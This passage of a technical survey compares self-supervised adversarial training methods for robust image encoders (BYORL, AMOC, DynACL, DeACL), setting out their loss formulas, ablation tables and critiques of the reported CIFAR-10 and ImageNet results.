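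Theorists have since tried to explain the predictor's role. In a simplified linear model, *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) finds that the collapsed solution is generally stable without a predictor. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes the predictor's effect to an extra gradient that removes the component common to all representations and makes their dimensions less correlated. However, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, avoided collapse without a predictor by changing where the gradient stops.

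BYOL is attractive for robust training because it tolerates smaller batches than SimCLR and depends less on heavy augmentation. When Grill and colleagues cut the batch from 4,096 images to 256, BYOL's accuracy held steady while SimCLR's fell. With random cropping alone, BYOL lost 13.1 points and SimCLR lost 27.6. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), methods without negatives now dominate ordinary image pretraining. One of the newer ones, LeJEPA, replaces the momentum encoder and stop-gradient with an explicit penalty on the distribution of the representations.

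### How BYORL attacks the online network

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, attack the view that goes into the online network and leave the target's view clean. The attack looks for the change that makes the prediction least similar to the target's output:

$$\hat\delta \approx \arg\min_{\delta \in S}\; \cos\big(\kappa_\theta(v + \delta),\, \gamma_\xi(v')\big)$$

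$S$ is the set of changes within the budget. Training then lowers BYOL's loss on the attacked view, $2 - 2\cos(\kappa_\theta(v + \hat\delta), \gamma_\xi(v'))$. If the attack cuts the cosine from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.4. As in BYOL, the two views then swap places. (The PGD update in the paper adds the gradient of the cosine, which would make the outputs more alike. It must be a misprint for a minus sign.)

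The online network never trains on a clean view. Gowal and colleagues considered passing both the clean and the attacked view through it and rewarding agreement between the two predictions, but found that this made collapse more likely. No attack can change a constant output, so an extra reward for stability pushes a network trained without negatives toward collapse. They also tried computing the attack through the target network, but training became less stable, which they attribute to batch normalization statistics that did not match attacked images.

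The encoder is a 34-layer ResNet, in most experiments two or four times the usual width. Training runs for 1,000 epochs in batches of 512. The augmentations are SimCLR's crops, flips and color changes, with the color changes at half strength. Accuracy varied little for color strengths between 0.1 and 0.5, though a strength of 0.3 gave accuracy 0.34 points higher than the chosen value. In some experiments, Gowal and colleagues supplement the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images.

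BYORL needs an unusually thorough attack during training. With the double-width network and no extra images, Gowal and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack used in training | Steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5 | 85.26 | 1.05 |
| PGD | 10 | 81.44 | 37.88 |
| PGD | 20 | 80.29 | 42.58 |
| PGD | 40 | 79.60 | 43.41 |
| AutoPGD | 10 | 80.49 | 40.59 |
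| AutoPGD | 40 | 80.47 | 43.64 |
| AutoPGD | 60 | 80.69 | 43.64 |

By default, BYORL uses 40 steps of AutoPGD, AutoAttack's variant of PGD with a shrinking step size. With five steps of plain PGD instead, the network learns to defeat the short attack but has almost no real robustness, a failure known as gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues conclude that robust representation learning in general is more prone to gradient masking than supervised training. That may be too broad, since ACL also trains with five steps and keeps more than 37% accuracy under AutoAttack. The weakness may be specific to losses without negatives.

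### Results with few labels

The robust accuracies come from a test that combines parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, another strong attack. Gowal and colleagues usually train the linear classifier on attacked images (ALF).

BYORL's best-known result is its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 128/255, or about 0.5. With all the labels and the half-million extra images, it reached 77.61%, compared with 72.91% for the best earlier method. With the extra images but only 500 labels, 1% of the training set, it reached 75.50%, still above the earlier best. Without the extra images, 500 labels gave 65.43%, almost four points below the 69.24% of an earlier supervised model that used every label.

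The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is harder. An attacker who changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 makes a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget above. The figures on CIFAR-10 with all the labels are:

| Network | Extra images | Linear classifier | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | None | ALF | 78.02 | 41.30 |
| ResNet-34, double width | None | ALF | 80.80 | 43.24 |
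| ResNet-34, quadruple width | None | ALF | 81.32 | 43.19 |
| ResNet-34, quadruple width | 500,000 | ALF | 84.96 | 52.75 |
| ResNet-34, quadruple width | 500,000 | SLF | 86.57 | 50.94 |

The extra images add more than nine points of robust accuracy, and widening the network adds about two. The encoder keeps most of its robustness with a linear classifier trained on clean images, losing 1.8 points here and half a point under the $\ell_2$ attack. RoCL lost more than seven points of PGD accuracy in the same comparison. An ordinary BYOL encoder had almost no robustness, scoring 0.00% under the $\ell_2$ attack with SLF and 0.05% with ALF.

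Gowal and colleagues compared BYORL with supervised adversarial training that used the same network design and pseudo-labels for the unlabeled images. As labels grew scarce, pseudo-labeling lost accuracy much faster than BYORL, which needed only 5% of the labels to reach its best accuracy. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labeling with few labels and a few percentage points less accurate with many. Across the experiments, BYORL with 1% of the labels matched or beat pseudo-labeling with 10% to 20%.

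This comparison favors BYORL because the pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained only on the few labels. In ACL's few-label experiment, a pretrained classifier supplied much better pseudo-labels, and cutting the labels to 1% then barely reduced robustness. Gowal and colleagues did not test a fairer baseline that takes its pseudo-labels from an ordinary BYOL encoder. Their results show the value of pretraining on unlabeled images more clearly than the value of adding attacks to it.

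When they moved the CIFAR-10 encoders to other datasets, BYORL did best on CIFAR-100. There it had 14.82% robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, against 7.21% for the encoder trained with labels, and 28.24% against 14.43% under the $\ell_2$ attack. On STL-10, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, BYORL led by almost five points under the $\ell_2$ attack when all the STL-10 labels were available, but the two were level under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. (One table in the paper gives BYORL 37.28% in that last case and the rival 37.79%, while another gives 37.79% to BYORL.)

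BYORL also works on ImageNet, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, half the usual one. A ResNet-50 four times as wide as the standard one reached 65.14% clean and 45.44% robust accuracy with all the labels, and 47.07% and 31.57% with 1% of them. The best supervised result at the time was 47.00%.

### BYORL beside the ResNet-18 results

BYORL's 52.75% is well above the 40.91% that ACL reached under AutoAttack with the same kind of linear classifier, but BYORL used far more resources. It learned from eleven times as many images and trained against 40 attack steps instead of five. Its encoder was a ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as ACL's ResNet-18, and quadrupling the network's width multiplied that number by about sixteen. The 77.61% is even less comparable with ResNet-18 figures at 8/255, because it measures resistance to a different and easier attack.

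BYORL's most comparable result is 41.30%, from a normal-width ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-10. This is about the same as ACL and slightly below AdvCL's 42.54%, even though BYORL used a deeper network and a longer training attack. The test attacks also differ somewhat, so a gap of a point or two means little. With training on CIFAR-10 alone, there is no sign that dropping the negatives made the encoder more robust.

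BYORL did much worse in a later comparison. In *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) report 16.20% PGD accuracy for BYORL on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.37% for ACL and 42.89% for RoCL. Plain adversarial training of SimSiam gave 32.28%. They attribute the lower accuracy of methods without negatives to the attack used in training, which can only push a view away from its positive, in no particular direction. A contrastive attack also pulls the view toward other images, which is what fools a classifier.

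They support this with a theorem, for a simplified two-class linear model, that attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations. The theorem seems a weak explanation, because PGD with the sign function usually drives many pixel values to the edge of the budget whichever loss it follows. The direction of the attack matters more, and here the experiments are convincing. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-5, Kim, Ha and colleagues aimed each attack at another image picked at random from the batch:

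| Method | Attack in training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Away from the positive | 75.40 | 4.34 |
| BYOL | Toward another image | 83.50 | 31.62 |
| SimSiam | Away from the positive | 66.36 | 36.53 |
| SimSiam | Toward another image | 77.08 | 47.58 |

Both methods performed better on clean and attacked images. The full method, TARO, picks an attack target that is similar to the image and easy to confuse with it. The training loss still contains no negatives, so other images seem to be useful mainly as targets for the attack.

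This does not explain why Gowal and colleagues' BYORL reached more than 41% without such targets. The length of the attack may account for much of the difference. BYORL's robust accuracy rose from about 1% with 5 attack steps to 43% with 40, so a rerun with a short attack could easily give 16%. An undirected attack may need many more steps to find harmful changes.

### AMOC: storing negatives from earlier batches

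AMOC keeps the negatives but draws them from earlier batches. It builds on Momentum Contrast (MoCo), which passes one view through a *query encoder* and the other through a momentum encoder called the *key encoder*. MoCo stores the key encoder's outputs in a queue, the *memory bank*, and uses them as negatives for later batches. New outputs replace the oldest ones. Because the key encoder changes slowly, representations from recent batches remain comparable with new ones.

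Attacked images complicate this, since the attacks change along with the network. Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training*, therefore keep two banks of 32,768 representations each, $M_{\mathrm{clean}}$ for clean images and $M_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for attacked ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \ell\big(q(\tilde{x}),\, k(\tilde{x}'),\, M_{\mathrm{clean}}\big) + (1 - \lambda)\, \ell\big(q(\tilde{x} + \delta),\, k(\tilde{x}'),\, M_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

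Here $\ell$ is the InfoNCE loss, $q$ and $k$ are the query and key encoders, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}'$ are two views of one image, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In both terms the positive $k(\tilde{x}')$ is clean, so the second term pulls an attacked view toward a clean one, which ACL never does. AMOC uses five attack steps and dual batch normalization. After each update, it passes the attacked views through the key encoder and adds the results to $M_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

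Xu and colleagues compared AMOC with ACL on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18:

| Method | Batch | Epochs | SLF, clean / PGD (%) | ALF, clean / PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 64 | 200 | 70.53 / 26.24 | 62.83 / 35.76 |
| ACL | 512 | 200 | 77.17 / 33.19 | 69.13 / 40.42 |
| ACL | 512 | 1,000 | 82.08 / 40.67 | 74.18 / 44.99 |
| AMOC | 64 | 200 | 77.74 / 37.56 | 73.29 / 43.39 |
| AMOC | 256 | 200 | 79.10 / 37.12 | 74.36 / 43.36 |
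| AMOC | 256 | 1,000 | 86.12 / 45.29 | 81.91 / 50.28 |

Batch size has little effect on AMOC, while ACL loses seven points under SLF when the batch shrinks from 512 to 64. Over five runs of 200 epochs, AMOC's lead was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe AMOC after 200 epochs as comparable to ACL after 1,000, which is roughly true under ALF, where AMOC trails by 1.6 points of PGD accuracy, but less so under SLF, where it trails by 3.6.

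Switching the evaluation to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the 200-epoch encoder with an attacked linear classifier from 43.46% to 34.61%. After adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) with TRADES, the encoder reached 48.75% under AutoAttack and 82.76% on clean images, compared with 47.07% and 81.11% for TRADES from random weights. ACL and AdvCL reached 49.27% and 49.77% under AutoAttack after AFF, with five times as many pretraining epochs.

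The second bank, AMOC's main novelty, contributes very little. When Xu and colleagues drew all the negatives from the clean bank, PGD accuracy fell by 0.25 points under SLF and 0.47 under ALF. They nevertheless call the adversarial bank essential. The length of the banks made no clear difference either. The choice of which encoder to attack mattered far more:

- With only the key encoder's view attacked, PGD accuracy under SLF was 0.00%.
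- With both views attacked and the adversarial bank, it was 34.44%.
- With both views attacked and the clean bank, training failed completely, and accuracy was 10%, the level of random guessing.

BYORL follows the same rule of attacking the network that gradient descent updates and leaving the slow copy's view clean.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeACL, think AMOC's lead over ACL probably came from its training settings. They note that ordinary MoCo and SimCLR encoders worked about equally well as teachers for a robust network, giving it 53.97% and 53.95% PGD accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because those encoders were trained without attacks, and a memory bank might matter more when training includes them. But AMOC's weight decay is $5 \times 10^{-4}$, 500 times the value that Zhang and colleagues list for ACL, and they found that weight decay strongly affects robustness in DeACL.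 This difference and the tiny effect of the second bank make their explanation the more likely one, though nobody has tested it by running ACL and AMOC with identical settings.

Another method, AdCo, uses the memory bank for a different kind of attack. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) describes how AdCo treats the stored negatives as trainable weights and pushes them toward the positives, so that the encoder has to make finer distinctions. AdCo changes only representations, so it does not train the encoder on attacked images.

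### A momentum encoder added to a contrastive method

DynACL, a successor to ACL that weakens the augmentation during training, keeps ACL's negatives but borrows BYOL's momentum encoder and stop-gradient. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Method | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.44 | 79.32 |
| With DynACL's schedule | 44.92 | 48.65 | 75.76 |
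| With schedule and stop-gradient | 45.02 | 48.57 | 75.00 |
| With schedule, stop-gradient and momentum encoder | 45.04 | 48.40 | 77.41 |

Adding a stop-gradient or a momentum encoder to DynACL changes robustness by less than a point. The momentum encoder raises clean accuracy by 2.4 points over the stop-gradient alone and by 1.7 over the version with neither. That is close to the 1.3 points SimCLR gained on ImageNet when Grill and colleagues gave it a target network. The small change in robustness makes it less likely that AMOC owed its robustness to the momentum encoder, although DynACL has no memory bank, so the comparison tests only the momentum encoder half of AMOC's design.

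## Weakening the augmentation as training proceeds: DynACL

DynACL keeps ACL's dual stream of clean and attacked pairs, but as pretraining proceeds, it crops and recolors the images less and gives the attacked pairs more weight. DynACL++ adds a short second stage that trains the encoder on pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ raised AutoAttack accuracy from ACL's 37.62% to 46.46%, slightly above the 46.23% that Luo and colleagues list for supervised adversarial training.

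### Why no fixed strength works well

Without attacks, contrastive pretraining on unlabeled images is nearly as accurate as supervised training. Luo and colleagues cite clean accuracies of 92.58% and 93.02%, respectively, on CIFAR-10. With attacks, ACL was 8.6 points less robust than supervised adversarial training. They attribute this gap to the strong augmentation that contrastive methods use.

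Contrastive learning needs that augmentation. Zhang, Wang and Wang (*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, 2025) explain why with the example of two cars. A tight crop of either car may show only a tire. Training pulls each crop's representation toward those of other views of the same car, and because the two tire crops look alike, this also brings the representations of the two cars closer together. Weak augmentation produces few such overlaps, while very strong augmentation also makes views from different classes overlap.

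Luo and colleagues trained ACL at several fixed augmentation strengths $s$, from 0 (flips only) to 1 (the default). The best AutoAttack accuracy was 41.79%, at $s = 0.5$, and weaker augmentation also lowered clean accuracy. They give two reasons why strong augmentation hurts robustness. Heavily altered training images look little like test images, so the robustness learned on them transfers poorly. Extreme crops from different classes can also be identical, such as all black or all white. This second problem may be rare, because they measured only the smallest distance between images of different classes, which a single pair of black crops would reduce to zero.

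AdvCL had already eased the conflict by cropping the clean views but attacking an uncropped copy of each image. DynACL uses strong augmentation early in training and weak augmentation late.

### The schedule

The augmentation strength at epoch $t$ is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}$$

$T$ is the total number of epochs, $K$ is the decay period, and the brackets $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ mean rounding down. The strength drops by $K/T$ every $K$ epochs and stays constant in between. With the default settings of $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 50$, it takes 20 values, each 0.05 lower than the last. At epoch 500, $t/K$ is 10, so the strength is $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$.

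The strength $s$ controls every random alteration except the horizontal flip. A crop keeps at least a share $1 - 0.9s$ of the image. Recoloring happens with probability $0.8s$ and changes brightness, contrast and saturation by up to $0.4s$. The image turns gray with probability $0.2s$. At a strength of 0.5, a crop keeps at least 55% of the image, so the smallest crop on CIFAR is about 24 pixels wide, compared with 10 at full strength. Recoloring weakens faster than cropping because both its probability and its size shrink, so at half strength the average color change is about a quarter as large.

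The loss changes along with the strength:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \big(1 - w(t)\big)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + \big(1 + w(t)\big)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w(t) = \lambda\big(1 - s(t)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are ACL's contrastive losses on the clean and the attacked pairs, both computed at the current strength. The reweighting rate $\lambda$ is 2/3 by default. At epoch 500, $w$ is $2/3 \times 0.5 = 1/3$, so the clean loss has weight 2/3 and the attacked loss has weight 4/3. Over a full run, the settings change as follows:

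| Epoch | Strength | Smallest crop (% of image) | Chance of recoloring (%) | Clean weight | Attacked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 32.5 | 60 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 55 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750 | 0.25 | 77.5 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

Luo and colleagues say that the strength falls to 0 and the weights end at 1/3 and 5/3, but their formula stops one step before those values, as the last row shows.

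Late in training, two clean views of an image are nearly identical apart from a possible flip. Matching them is easy, so the encoder probably learns little from the clean loss. The attack can still push the views apart by changing every pixel value in both by up to 8/255. DynACL therefore resembles supervised adversarial training on nearly unaltered images at this stage, except that every image is its own class.

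### DynACL++: pseudo-labels after pretraining

Like AdvCL, DynACL++ prepares the encoder for classification by training it on pseudo-labels from clusters. However, it does this only after pretraining and takes the clusters from its own encoder:

1. Run the training images through the encoder with its clean normalization set, and cluster the representations with k-means to get the pseudo-labels.
2. Switch to the attacked normalization set, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on the pseudo-labels for 10 epochs without attacks.
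3. Unfreeze the encoder and train it together with the classifier for 25 epochs, using the TRADES loss and the same pseudo-labels.

None of these steps uses a true label. The clusters come from the clean set because it is more accurate on ordinary images, so they should match the real classes better.

The second step protects the encoder from the new classifier, which starts with random weights and would at first pass back gradients that push the encoder in arbitrary directions. Luo and colleagues borrowed this order of steps from work on ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test DynACL++ without the second step, so its contribution is unclear.

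The stage adds about an hour to a pretraining run of more than a day. Addepalli and colleagues point out that it would also work with several other methods, including their own. A comparison between DynACL++ and a method without such a stage therefore partly measures the stage's effect.

DynACL++ also comes in two versions. In Luo and colleagues' published code, the script for linear classifiers produces an encoder with only the attacked normalization set, while the script for full fine-tuning or training with few labels keeps both sets.

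### What each part adds

Luo and colleagues tested the schedule and the post-processing separately on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF):

| Method | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.44 | 79.32 |
| Post-processing only | 43.24 | 45.48 | 77.40 |
| Schedule only (DynACL) | 45.04 | 48.40 | 77.41 |
| Both (DynACL++) | 46.46 | 49.21 | 79.81 |

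The momentum encoder and stop-gradient in DynACL, which come from BYOL, hardly affect its robustness. The gains look genuine because PGD and AutoAttack accuracy rise by almost the same amount. DynACL++'s accuracy drops by less than three points when the test changes from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with almost eight for AdvCL.

The benefits of the schedule and the post-processing overlap. The schedule alone adds 7.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy to plain ACL, and the post-processing alone adds 5.6. When the other part is already in place, the schedule adds only 3.2 points and the post-processing only 1.4. One possible reason is that both bring the training images closer to the test images. The schedule is designed to do this, and the post-processing would do it too if it uses mild augmentation, as supervised adversarial training usually does.

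Clean accuracy follows a different pattern. Either part alone lowers it by almost two points, but the two together raise it by half a point. For an encoder that already has the schedule, the post-processing helps more on clean images than on attacked ones, most of all on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy and then clean accuracy, in percent:

| Dataset | ACL | DynACL | DynACL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
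| CIFAR-100 | 15.68 / 45.34 | 19.25 / 45.73 | 20.05 / 52.26 |
| STL-10 | 33.24 / 71.21 | 46.59 / 69.67 | 47.21 / 70.93 |

On STL-10, the schedule adds more than 13 points of robustness, by far its largest gain.

The schedule combines several changes, and milder augmentation alone may account for much of its effect. On CIFAR-10, halving the strength and keeping it fixed raised ACL from 37.62% to 41.79%, almost half of the total improvement. Changing the strength over time, together with the reweighting and the two parts borrowed from BYOL, added another 3.3 points, and the post-processing added the last 1.4.

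### Tuning the schedule

The reweighting makes a clear difference. With the full DynACL++ method on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues measured:

| Reweighting rate $\lambda$ | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 77.83 |
| 1/3 | 45.63 | 79.55 |
| 1/2 | 46.23 | 79.85 |
| 2/3 | 46.46 | 79.81 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 80.46 |

Without reweighting, the method loses 1.7 points of robustness and 2.0 points of clean accuracy. If reweighting helps about as much before the post-processing, it would account for about half of the 3.3-point gain over the best fixed strength, and gradually weakening the augmentation would add only about 1.6 points. Luo and colleagues did not test this directly, which would require training at a fixed strength of 0.5 with extra weight on the attacked loss.

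Clean accuracy improves when the clean loss gets less weight because the finished encoder runs with the attacked normalization set, even on clean images. The clean loss never trains that set, so shifting weight to the attacked loss favors the normalization used at test time.

The decay period matters less. AutoAttack accuracy was 45.77% when the strength changed every epoch, 45.99% when it changed every 25 epochs, 46.46% with a period of 50 and 45.79% with 100. Luo and colleagues suggest that very frequent changes leave the network too little time to adapt to each kind of image. However, the results differ by at most 0.7 points, and each setting has only one reported result, so the 50-epoch period may have scored highest by chance.

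The same experiment included a run with constant strength, which reached 40.76% under AutoAttack and 70.83% on clean images. This looks like the "post-processing only" setting in the first ablation, yet that scored 43.24% and 77.40%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the two runs may have differed in the momentum encoder or in the strength they kept constant. If the lower AutoAttack score is the baseline, the schedule adds 5.7 points to the post-processing instead of 3.2.

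Another variant stopped weakening the augmentation at epoch 700, when the strength had reached 0.3. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.6 points to 45.89%, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 80.14%. The very weak augmentation of the last 300 epochs therefore contributes little to the result.

### Longer pretraining and overfitting

Supervised adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented it on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The effect was so large that stopping plain adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods published by then.

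Luo and colleagues found that DynACL, without post-processing, kept improving on CIFAR-10 even when pretraining lasted 2,000 epochs, twice the usual length. In their long runs, the supervised network began to overfit soon after epoch 100 and eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy.

The schedule is probably not why DynACL avoids overfitting, since plain ACL, with its constant augmentation, also kept gaining PGD accuracy throughout pretraining. Contrastive pretraining in general may be harder to overfit because it has no class labels to memorize and draws new views of each image every time. ACL's steady rise is better evidence of this than DynACL's, because strong augmentation holds down DynACL's robustness early in the run. Weakening it would therefore raise the curve even if the network were overfitting a little.

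However, Yu and colleagues reported that one contrastive method, AdvCL, overfit severely when they trained it for 1,000 epochs. This may be because AdvCL uses pseudo-labels throughout training, which makes it more like supervised training. DynACL++ uses them for only 35 epochs, so the same problem has less time to develop.

Luo and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes when the trained weights move slightly. The loss surface was much flatter for DynACL++ than for ACL. Earlier research had linked flat surfaces to robustness on new images, so Luo and colleagues suggest that this explains DynACL++'s better results. The plots don't include DynACL without post-processing, so they can't show whether DynACL itself or the post-processing flattened the surface.

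### Full fine-tuning and few labels

DynACL's advantage is largest when the encoder stays frozen. Training the linear classifier on attacked images (ALF) raises DynACL's AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 45.72%, compared with 3.3 points for ACL. DynACL therefore comes close to AdvCL's original aim of an encoder that is robust under an ordinary classifier.

After adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF), most of DynACL's lead over ACL disappears. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues measured 49.46% for ACL, 50.54% for DynACL and 50.31% for DynACL++. True labels serve the same purpose as the pseudo-labels and work better, which would explain why the post-processing no longer helps.

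The post-processing in DynACL++ worsened results on STL-10. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the published encoders in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, DynACL reached 45.64% and DynACL++ reached 41.84%, below ACL's 43.21%. A user who plans to fine-tune the whole network on labeled images has little reason to add the post-processing.

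The benefit is also modest when few labels exist. With ACL's few-label procedure and 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, DynACL++ reached 48.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.47% for ACL. With 1% of the labels, DynACL++ reached 46.95% and ACL 45.65%. The schedule seems to contribute almost nothing with 1% of the labels, because Xu and colleagues measured 45.78% for DynACL without post-processing and 45.63% for ACL.

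### Corrupted images and larger networks

Xu and colleagues retested the published CIFAR-10 encoder with a clean linear classifier. They confirmed its robustness (45.05%) but measured a clean accuracy of 75.39%, not the reported 77.41%. The lower figure is close to what Luo and colleagues found without a momentum encoder, so the published weights may come from a version trained without one.

Xu and colleagues suspect that weak augmentation late in training makes the encoder less robust to non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. Their evidence is that ACL did better than DynACL on corrupted CIFAR-10 images under SLF. At the mildest level of corruption, ACL's accuracy was 76.57% and DynACL's was 73.92%. At the most severe level, the two were almost equal, at 62.78% and 62.51%.

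The CIFAR-10 figures don't support the suspicion well, because DynACL was already 2.9 points behind ACL on clean images in these tests and corruption did not widen the gap. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer comparison because the two encoders had the same clean accuracy. DynACL was one point better under mild corruption and 1.2 points worse under severe corruption, so any loss of tolerance is small. After AFF, DynACL was slightly ahead at every level of corruption on both datasets.

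The results for larger networks are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that DynACL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.01% with a ResNet-34 and 47.19% with a ResNet-50, about two points above the ResNet-18. It fell to 41.13% with a wide 28-layer ResNet, which they attribute to the smaller batches of 128 images that their hardware required.

Addepalli and colleagues used DynACL++ to train a wide 34-layer ResNet, which has about four times as many parameters as a ResNet-18. The network reached 45.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a point below the published DynACL++ result for ResNet-18, while TRADES gained four points from the same change of network.

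## Splitting the task into two stages: DeACL and later distillation methods

RoCL, ACL, AdvCL, BYORL and DynACL each train an encoder to represent images and resist attacks in a single run. These goals conflict, because contrastive learning does best with strong augmentation and very little weight decay, while adversarial training does best with weak augmentation and more weight decay. DynACL handles the conflict by weakening the augmentation as training proceeds. Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning (DeACL), by Zhang and colleagues, avoids it by training in two stages. The first stage trains an ordinary encoder without attacks. The second trains another network adversarially, using the first network's representations in place of labels. Only the second stage involves attacks, and it is much shorter, so DeACL is also several times faster than the single-run methods.

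### The two stages

The first stage is plain SimCLR, which trains a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs. DeACL then discards the projection head and freezes the encoder. The frozen encoder is the *teacher*, and its representation of each training image becomes the target for a second ResNet-18, the *student*. Training one network to match another's outputs is called *distillation*.

With $f_1$ for the teacher and $f_2$ for the student, the loss for an image $x$ is

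$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f_2(x),\, f_1(x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f_2(x + \delta),\, f_2(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the student's output for the clean image toward the teacher's. The second pulls the student's output for the attacked image toward its own output for the clean one. If the two cosine similarities are 0.9 and 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 2, the loss is $-0.9 - 1.2 = -2.1$, and the lowest possible value is $-3$. The loss has the same structure as the TRADES loss, with the teacher's vector in place of the label.

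The attack needs no label either. It looks for the change within the budget of 8/255 that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's vector:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \cos\big(f_2(x + \delta),\, f_1(x)\big)$$

PGD generates the adversarial images in five steps of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss on CIFAR-10, which drops the clean term and pulls the student's output for the attacked image directly toward the teacher's vector. With a linear classifier trained on clean images (SLF), the simpler loss gave higher clean accuracy than the full loss (82.68% against 80.17%) but lower AutoAttack accuracy (41.50% against 45.31%).

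The weight $\lambda$ trades clean accuracy for robustness, as the corresponding weight does in TRADES:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.81 | 51.63 | 41.50 |
| 2 | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| 3 | 78.11 | 54.51 | 45.61 |
| 5 | 75.70 | 55.10 | 44.82 |

A weight of 2 achieves nearly all the available robustness. Above 3, accuracy still rises under PGD but not under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

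### Why a fragile teacher can produce a robust student

The teacher is an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which an attack can defeat almost every time. A robust student can still learn from it because DeACL runs the teacher only on clean images. The teacher's output jumps when an image changes slightly, but those jumps are never part of the student's training. The teacher supplies one vector for each clean image, and the second term of the loss trains the student to keep its own output nearly constant around that image. A human label works the same way in supervised adversarial training. The word "truck" contains no information about what happens to the picture under attack, so the robustness comes from the training procedure.

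DeACL normally initializes the student with a copy of the teacher's weights, but a student initialized with random weights did about as well, with 44.63% accuracy under AutoAttack. The student's robustness therefore doesn't come from its starting weights.

The teacher's fragility does have a cost, though. Some of what its vectors encode probably depends on faint patterns that a change of 8/255 can erase. A student can't both reproduce that information and hold its output steady, so it has to give some of it up. Addepalli and colleagues, who developed a successor to DeACL called ProFeAT, measured this on CIFAR-100 with a wide 34-layer ResNet. Their teacher had 70.85% clean accuracy and no robustness. A student trained to copy it without attacks reached an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the teacher and 64.90% clean accuracy. With DeACL's loss, the similarity was only 0.78. Clean accuracy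 fell to 50.71%, and robust accuracy rose from zero to 24.63%. (These robust accuracies come from GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in much less time.)

In the same setting, they replaced the teacher with a network trained by TRADES with labels. This teacher was 11 points less accurate on clean images, but its student had higher clean accuracy (54.86%) and robust accuracy (27.17%). The student's similarity to this teacher was again 0.94, so a robust network can reproduce another robust network's vectors much more faithfully than a fragile network's. The better teacher had also learned the classes from labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fragility.

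### What the second stage needs

Zhang and colleagues changed one setting of the second stage at a time and tested each student with SLF on CIFAR-10. The default uses a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, weak augmentation (small shifts and flips), no projection head and no negatives.

| Change to the second stage | AutoAttack (%) | PGD (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 45.31 | 53.95 | 80.17 |
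| Weight decay $10^{-6}$ | 34.77 | 40.45 | 81.88 |
| Weight decay $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 24.80 | 33.45 | 55.76 |
| Strong augmentation, clean images only | 34.47 | 45.45 | 74.85 |
| Strong augmentation, attacked images only | 7.62 | 18.36 | 79.93 |
| Strong augmentation throughout | 6.93 | 17.43 | 48.12 |
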